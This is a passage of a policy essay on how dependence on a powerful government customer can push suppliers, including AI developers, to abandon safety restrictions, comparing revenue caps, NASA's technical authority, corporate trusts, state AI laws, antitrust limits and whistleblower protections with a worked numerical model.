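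The answer changes if Quill discovers that errors in its maps are sending the trucks towards mines. It should warn the army immediately, and if nobody answers, switching off the service may save the drivers' lives. So a rule against ever interrupting a product in use would be too simple.

Officials feared that Anthropic might act like Quill, although Anthropic could not switch Claude off. OpenAI's position is less clear. Tillipman thinks the department accepted OpenAI's terms partly because they removed the risk of a shutdown during an operation, but also asks which term would prevail if OpenAI's safety systems blocked a lawful request.

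### How punishment can silence warnings

Even a government that is entitled to overrule a supplier needs to hear the supplier's warnings. TechNet and three other trade associations told the appeals court that if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a security finding, technology companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk. They also said their members want to exercise their free speech rights without the threat of unlawful interference. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the penalties could "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how the technology might go wrong.

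The associations' brief is mostly about contracts and compliance costs, so applying it to safety warnings is an inference, but a reasonable one. If the army had just tried to ruin another supplier for refusing its terms, Hollin's managers might wonder how it would react to bad news about their fuses. They might describe the fault more mildly, or wait for the army to ask.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the law adds to this worry. The court considered a supplier's actions and not its motives, so a restriction based on failed tests could count as a risk just as easily as one meant to steer policy. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for one of the four associations, objects that the ruling confuses open contract terms with hostile acts.

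Even asking how the government uses a company's technology can be risky. According to Parloff's notes of the July hearing, Harlow said it was not any company executive's place to question how and why the military was using the company's technology. Lin asked whether the Anthropic executive might only have been asking if Claude was a good choice for the operation. Harlow said the record ruled this out, but would not describe the question in public. An engineer at another company who suspected a fault might reasonably hesitate to ask about it.

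Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, pointed out that a real saboteur would promise anything and then do the damage, rather than take a public stand on usage restrictions. The government said it feared undisclosed limits, and Harlow said the department needed developers to be forthright about theirs. Punishing a company for limits it disclosed gives other companies a reason to hide theirs.

However, the D.C. Circuit found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. If so, a supplier that gives a warning and still sells, as Hollin should, may have little to fear. Many military manufacturers can also limit their liability by reporting dangers. Nobody has publicly identified a warning that a supplier withheld because of Anthropic's exclusion, though one would be hard to find. The deterrent effect is probably greatest for early suspicions, because a company can more easily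 justify keeping quiet about a hunch than about a failed test.

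## Rules and structures that protect safety decisions

A supplier that expects punishment for refusing a customer's request will find it hard to keep a safety rule, even if its managers believe in it. Regulators and companies have tried to make refusal easier by limiting how much of a supplier's income comes from one customer, giving the decision to people who don't depend on the sale, or holding every supplier to the same rule so that the customer gains nothing by switching. The designers mostly had private customers in mind, and a government can get around some of these tools.

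### Revenue caps

US regulations limit how much a credit rating agency can depend on one client. Under Rule 17g-5, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a registered agency may not issue or maintain a rating at the request of a client that provided 10% or more of its net revenue in the last financial year. The SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007) separates conflicts of interest that an agency must manage, such as taking fees from the companies it rates, from those it must avoid altogether, such as relying on one of those companies for a tenth of its revenue. Agencies also send the SEC a yearly list of their 20 largest clients, so the regulator can see which clients are near the limit.

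The cap rarely affects the big agencies because they have thousands of clients. The favouritism that Efing and Hau found probably involved banks that provided much less than 10%. Small agencies are more likely to reach the limit, and in 2008 the SEC gave one of them, LACE Financial, a temporary exemption. Without exemptions, a cap meant to protect independence could keep new competitors out of the market.

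The international ethics code for auditors takes a more gradual approach. According to ICAEW's *Fees charged to audit clients*, the code now sets an explicit fee threshold for clients that are public interest entities, such as listed companies and banks. If one of these clients provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it signs the second year's opinion. If this continues for five years, the firm must resign unless there is a compelling public-interest reason to stay. It must also disclose that it has passed the threshold. For other clients the threshold is 30%, and passing it can lead to a review but not a forced resignation.

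The code allows clients to negotiate and pay the audit fee, as they usually do. The IESBA, the board that writes the code, acknowledges that this might threaten independence, but says that people who use the accounts generally accept the practice.

Neither rule would work well for a government customer. The Defense Department provides 65% of Lockheed Martin's sales, so a 15% cap would force the company to stop making most of its weapons or the department to stop buying them. Anthropic gets less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts, so the cap would not affect it. A cap might suit a company in between, such as a young software firm that could find other buyers but finds it easier to rely on one agency.

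The outside review used for auditors would be easier to adapt than the cap. If an agency provided more than 15% of a supplier's revenue for two years, the supplier could be required to get an independent engineer's opinion before relaxing any safety rule the agency disliked. The agency could keep buying, and the engineer's opinion would be on record.

### Other customers and agreed exits

Companies can also reduce their dependence voluntarily by finding other customers. This is hard for defence manufacturers. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, joked that the industry's record of converting to civilian work was "unblemished by success". Software companies can find other customers much more easily, but this only protects them against a customer whose main threat is to leave. The government's penalties against Anthropic, for example, most threatened its business with private customers.

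Disclosing a major customer shows investors and journalists which relationship to examine, but it doesn't reduce the company's dependence. Disclosing the contract's safety terms would help more, because dropping a restriction for an agency would be more likely to damage the company's reputation if its other customers could see it. In many of the most important cases, this isn't possible because the contracts are classified.

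A contract can also limit what a supplier loses when it ends. Most US federal contracts let the government terminate them for its own convenience. The government then pays for the work done so far, plus a reasonable profit on it, but not the profit the supplier expected to make later. In the original concession model, the company with a 40% customer saw a 50% chance of losing $500 million, including $100 million of specialised investment. If the contract reimbursed that investment, the expected loss from refusing would fall from $250 million to $200 million, the same as the cost of conceding. A slightly more generous settlement would make refusing the better choice.

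The parties could go further and specify that if they disagree about a safety restriction, the customer's only remedy is to leave after a six-month transition. Such a clause would have covered the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department almost exactly. However, American courts assume that a government keeps its sovereign powers unless the contract unmistakably gives them up. So an agency might honour the clause while another part of the government used a security statute or an export control against the supplier.

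### NASA's technical authority

Other tools leave the company dependent but change who makes the decision. The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven, because foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Engineers had wanted photographs taken of the wing in orbit, but managers did not get them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove that something was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers did before the Challenger launch.

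The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA gave this role to its chief engineer, and later divided it among officials responsible for engineering, safety and health. If a project manager disagrees with these officials, either side can take the dispute up the chain of command to NASA's administrator.

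The system faced a serious test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both went on record against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might still come off part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely.

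Griffin might have been wrong even though the shuttle landed safely. But he knew about the objections and took responsibility for rejecting them, whereas the officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger said they had never heard Thiokol's objections. A safety authority that can be overruled is still useful if a senior person must sign the decision to overrule it.

The US Navy created a similar system, SUBSAFE, after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Officials who are separate from the managers building a submarine must certify that it can keep water out and recover from flooding. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. But the system relies on suppliers' test results, and a metallurgist at Bradken, a foundry that cast steel parts for the Navy's submarines, falsified strength tests for about three decades.

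These authorities suit a government customer unusually well because they are part of the customer. A supplier with a safety concern can appeal to someone in the agency whose job doesn't depend on the schedule. But the authorities protect things the agency also wants, such as a shuttle's safe return. Nobody at the Navy is responsible for defending a supplier's restriction on what the Navy may do.

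### Separating safety from sales

A supplier can create the same separation inside the company. The SEC required it of rating agencies in 2014, when it prohibited them from issuing a rating if anyone who helped decide it also took part in sales or was influenced by sales considerations. Small agencies can apply for an exemption because they may not have enough staff to divide the work.

The ban has had some effect. In 2022 S&P paid a $20 million penalty over a 2017 mortgage deal in which its commercial staff had pressed its analysts about the rating. S&P had itself reported the problem to the SEC, which a company is more likely to do if it expects a harsher penalty for staying silent. No comparable rule covers defence suppliers or AI developers. A government agency could write one into its contracts, but it has little reason to if the pressure comes from its own officials.

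Some companies make a board committee responsible for safety. Boeing set up an aerospace safety committee in 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, and had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of the heads of its business units. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. A board committee can read reports and question executives, but it may find out very late what is happening in a factory. The rest of the board can also outvote the committee or replace its members.

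Advisory boards are weaker still. Axon ignored its ethics board's vote on Taser drones, and in 2019 Google dissolved an outside AI council nine days after announcing it, because of a dispute over who was on it. Board members' main power is to resign and say why, which works only if the company cares about the publicity and the members are free to talk. Members advising on classified work probably would not be free to talk.

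### Public benefit companies and Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty might lead some investors to value the stock less.

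The duty protects directors who refuse a profitable contract, but it doesn't require them to refuse. A director could argue that keeping a powerful customer serves the company's purpose, since the company can't make AI safer if it goes bankrupt. Delaware law also lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce the duty, so a member of the public who was surveilled using the company's product could not.

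Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to strengthen the duty. The trustees hold a single special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors but gives them no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says this is meant to make them independent enough to balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. In the concession model's terms, the trustees would not personally lose money if a customer left.

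In October 2026, the Trust had an empty seat and four members, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*: Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Stubbs also belongs to a group that advises the government on national security. People with national security experience can judge whether a military request is reasonable, but they may also be more inclined to sympathise with it.

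The trustees' power is indirect. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought the chief executive was about to give up an important restriction, they could advise against it or replace directors, but replacing directors might take longer than the three days Hegseth gave Anthropic to answer his ultimatum. There is no public sign that the trustees took part in the company's decision to refuse.

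The Trust's majority on the board also depends on filling the seats it controls. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, described a board with seven seats in early October, four of them for directors chosen by the Trust. One of those four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Anthropic's seven founders hold another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so ordinary investors can't outvote them. Lichtenberg reports that this share lapses once the founders' group has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold shares with no vote, so a large intermediary that wanted to please the government couldn't use its shares to change Anthropic's policy.

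But the founders may be able to overrule the Trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that they can do so together with employees. Outsiders can't check all the conditions because the trust agreement is private. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. If so, the Trust may be better at noticing that the company is badly run than at judging whether a particular safeguard is worth angering an agency over.

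### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but it could not run the company without staff and money. The board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and major investors wanted him back. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors resigned.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

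The committee has more direct power than Anthropic's trustees because it can stop a release without replacing anyone. But most members of the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, and the Foundation owned about a quarter of the company. If a government reduced OpenAI's value by excluding it from federal work, the Foundation would lose money too. The power to stop releases also may not cover a contract clause about how the military uses a model that OpenAI has already released.

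| Body | Who can overrule it | Who can remove its members |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's technical authorities | NASA's administrator | NASA's leadership |
| A company's board safety committee | The full board | The board, and the shareholders who elect it |
| Anthropic's Trust | The founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz | Trustees choose their successors, but the full rules are private |
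| OpenAI's safety committee | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board |
| An advisory board | The chief executive | The company |

None of these answers includes the customer, so they give some protection against an agency that wants a particular official replaced. But they give little protection against an agency that can damage the whole company, because trustees and directors also have to consider the company's survival.

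### The state AI laws

A company can more easily refuse a customer's unsafe request if the law would punish it for agreeing. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

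Both laws mostly require a company to keep the promises in its own framework. A developer can relax a rule by publishing a new version, so the laws may slow a concession and make it public without preventing it. An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could discover that a company had kept its published rule but stopped applying it to one customer. But if developers choose their own auditors, those auditors could have the same reason to be lenient as the ones in Gujarat.

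State laws also help little against a federal customer. SB 53 has an exclusion for lawful federal activity, and states generally can't regulate how the federal government does its work. The federal government may also try to remove the laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a White House proposal to override state AI laws, though Congress has not enacted it. A government that disliked a supplier's safety commitment could therefore press the supplier to abandon it and also weaken the law supporting it.

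### Federal law and procurement rules

A federal statute on what agencies may do with AI would avoid some of these problems because it would bind the customer. It would also change existing contracts without renegotiation. If Congress banned a form of AI surveillance, an "any lawful use" clause would stop covering it at every supplier, including those that had never objected. Members of Congress proposed safeguards for military AI in 2026, as Just Security describes, but Axios reported in the spring that progress had stalled.

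Procurement rules are easier to adopt than statutes, but they won't protect a supplier for long if the government changes its mind, because they are also easier to change. Federal purchasing rules seem to have made contractors pollute less, and an agency could use the same method to reward suppliers that test their products well or disclose their limits early. But Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" in every AI contract was also a procurement rule, and he needed only a memorandum to issue it.

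### Joint commitments and antitrust law

Suppliers could also agree to keep the same rule, as Ashby and Birch needed to do in the two-supplier game. But promises without a penalty are easy to drop, and a company that suspects its rivals will drop theirs has a reason to do so first. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. Less than two years later, Anthropic, one of the sixteen, dropped its unilateral promise to pause.

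A binding agreement between competitors would be more reliable, but it might be illegal. American antitrust law restricts such agreements, and good intentions are often not a defence. In the 1970s a society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that competitors can't justify such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is unsafe.

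A later case is even closer to the position of defence suppliers. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city, their only customer for this work, raised their fees. The city gave in within two weeks. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott was illegal price-fixing, even though the lawyers argued that better pay would improve representation.

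AI developers that jointly refused to supply mass surveillance would not be asking for more money, so a court might judge them less harshly. The Supreme Court has protected boycotts with political aims, such as one that civil rights campaigners organised against white merchants in Mississippi. But those campaigners were customers, not competing sellers. A company's lawyers would probably advise it not to join such a refusal, because the government could sue and that difference might matter in court.

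Companies can cooperate in ways that carry less antitrust risk. A company can adopt a rule on its own, publish it and hope that others follow. Antitrust law also generally permits companies to lobby together for a law that binds all of them. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, but this is of little use to suppliers that want to jointly refuse the Defense Department, which the president controls.

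### Whistleblowers and courts

Employees can make a company's concessions harder to hide by reporting them. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious AI risks if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. But someone who revealed that a company had quietly dropped a limit on military surveillance might have no protection, because of the exclusion for lawful federal activity.

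Federal law bars contractors from punishing employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety connected with a government contract. But complaints of retaliation go to the contracting agency's inspector general, and the head of that agency decides whether to order a remedy. The main statute also excludes the intelligence agencies. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the inspectors general of about 17 agencies, including the Defense Department.

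Congress has sometimes protected whistleblowers more effectively than any procedure. After Allan McDonald testified about Thiokol's objections to the Challenger launch, the company took away much of his responsibility. Members of Congress threatened to stop NASA from awarding Thiokol more contracts, and the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the booster joints. Thiokol's dependence on the government helped protect someone who had defended a safety rule, because the pressure came from politicians rather than from the managers the engineers had challenged.

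Suppliers can also sue, but that takes time and money. Anthropic won an early order suspending some of the penalties, but it waited almost six months after its designation for Lin's final ruling and lost in the other court. A smaller company might have run out of money or customers before the first hearing.

### How each tool changes the invented figures

Two of the companies in the concession model conceded. One relied on the customer for 40% of its business. The other relied on the customer for 10%, but that customer could also damage the rest of its business. Both companies estimated the cost of conceding at $200 million and the chance of losing the customer at 50%.

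Suppose a regulator limits each customer to 15% of a company's revenue, and the first company replaces the lost sales. It would then lose $187.5 million, including its specialised investment, if the customer left. The expected loss from refusing falls to about $94 million, so the company refuses. In this model, any cap below 32% would have the same effect. The second company is already under the cap, so the cap doesn't affect it.

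The regulator could instead make conceding more expensive. Suppose it catches one in four companies that secretly weaken a published rule, and fines each one it catches $300 million. This adds $75 million to the expected cost of conceding, which is enough to make both companies refuse.

A common legal floor makes it illegal for any supplier to sell the product without the rule, so the customer has no reason to switch suppliers. Suppose the chance of losing the customer then falls to 10%. Refusing to drop the rule is now the better choice for both companies by a wide margin.

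| Expected loss from refusing, compared with the cost of conceding | 40% of revenue | 10% of revenue, plus harm to other business |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $250m against $200m: concede | $212.5m against $200m: concede |
| Cap of 15% | $94m against $200m: refuse | $212.5m against $200m: concede |
| $300m fine, 25% chance of being caught | $250m against $275m: refuse | $212.5m against $275m: refuse |
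| Common legal floor | $50m against $200m: refuse | $42.5m against $200m: refuse |

The cap would cost the first company much more if it could not replace the lost sales. The company has $600 million in revenue from other customers, so it could sell only about $106 million a year to the capped customer. Over five years it would lose about $294 million in profit, more than the $250 million expected loss that made it concede.

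At a 25% chance of being caught, the fine in this example would have to exceed $200 million to change the first company's decision and $50 million to change the second's. Both amounts are far larger than any fine in the state AI laws. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. Fines of that size may still matter if they lead to lawsuits or bad publicity, but they would not outweigh the loss of a major customer.

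The legal floor looks best because it removes much of the customer's reason to leave. It only needs to reduce the chance of losing the customer to just under 40% for the first company and 47% for the second. It would fail if the customer could buy abroad, build the product itself, or get an exemption from the law, which governments can often grant themselves but private customers rarely can.

### When the customer is also the overseer

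The newest federal arrangement for AI safety has this problem. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

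- The company monitors its models during training and use, for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The design is sensible and resembles the controls large companies use for their accounts, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in almost the same words in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

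In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, to put minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment.

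The officials who oversee the accord have other powers over the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and his agencies use AI. Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, negotiated with Anthropic for the Defense Department and wrote the assessment calling the company a supply chain risk. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael will build the system companies use to report breaches and other incidents to the government. The task force has warned that it will not tolerate late reports or a failure to take responsibility.

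A company has good reasons to report problems to the department, which may be running the same model on a classified network. But the company would also be telling an official who buys AI that its product has a fault. If it was refusing one of the department's terms at the time, it might worry that Michael's office would use the report against it, since a record of past incidents could support another finding that its products were a risk. Companies might then report only the problems they couldn't hide.

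*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders also include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, and the chairman's involvement may reassure them that this is legal. It probably wouldn't reassure them that they could legally agree with each other to refuse a request from the Pentagon. The controls listed in the accord concern what the models can do and don't mention limits on what a government may do with them.

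Secrecy makes the conflict harder to assess. In September, the advocacy group ARI and others asked Trump to publish a separate voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models (ARI, 2026). They objected to a confidential process that would give the government priority access to the models. An agency that tests a model before its release can discover dangerous faults, but it can also learn what it would like to buy. Without published rules, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers ever ask a company to remove a safeguard.

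The government could reduce the conflict by separating the agencies that buy AI from those that check it. Congress made a similar split in nuclear power in 1974, when it divided up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. According to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, a centre in the Commerce Department already leads the testing of unreleased models that the three companies share. But Commerce also controls exports, a power it used on two of Anthropic's models in June, and it answers to the same president as the agencies that buy AI.

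GAO is better protected from the executive branch because it works for Congress. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. GAO could audit how the Defense Department uses AI, whether suppliers' warnings reach senior officials, and what happens to suppliers that give those warnings. It would need access to classified programmes. It can also only recommend changes, so a department could ignore its findings unless Congress attached conditions to the department's funding.
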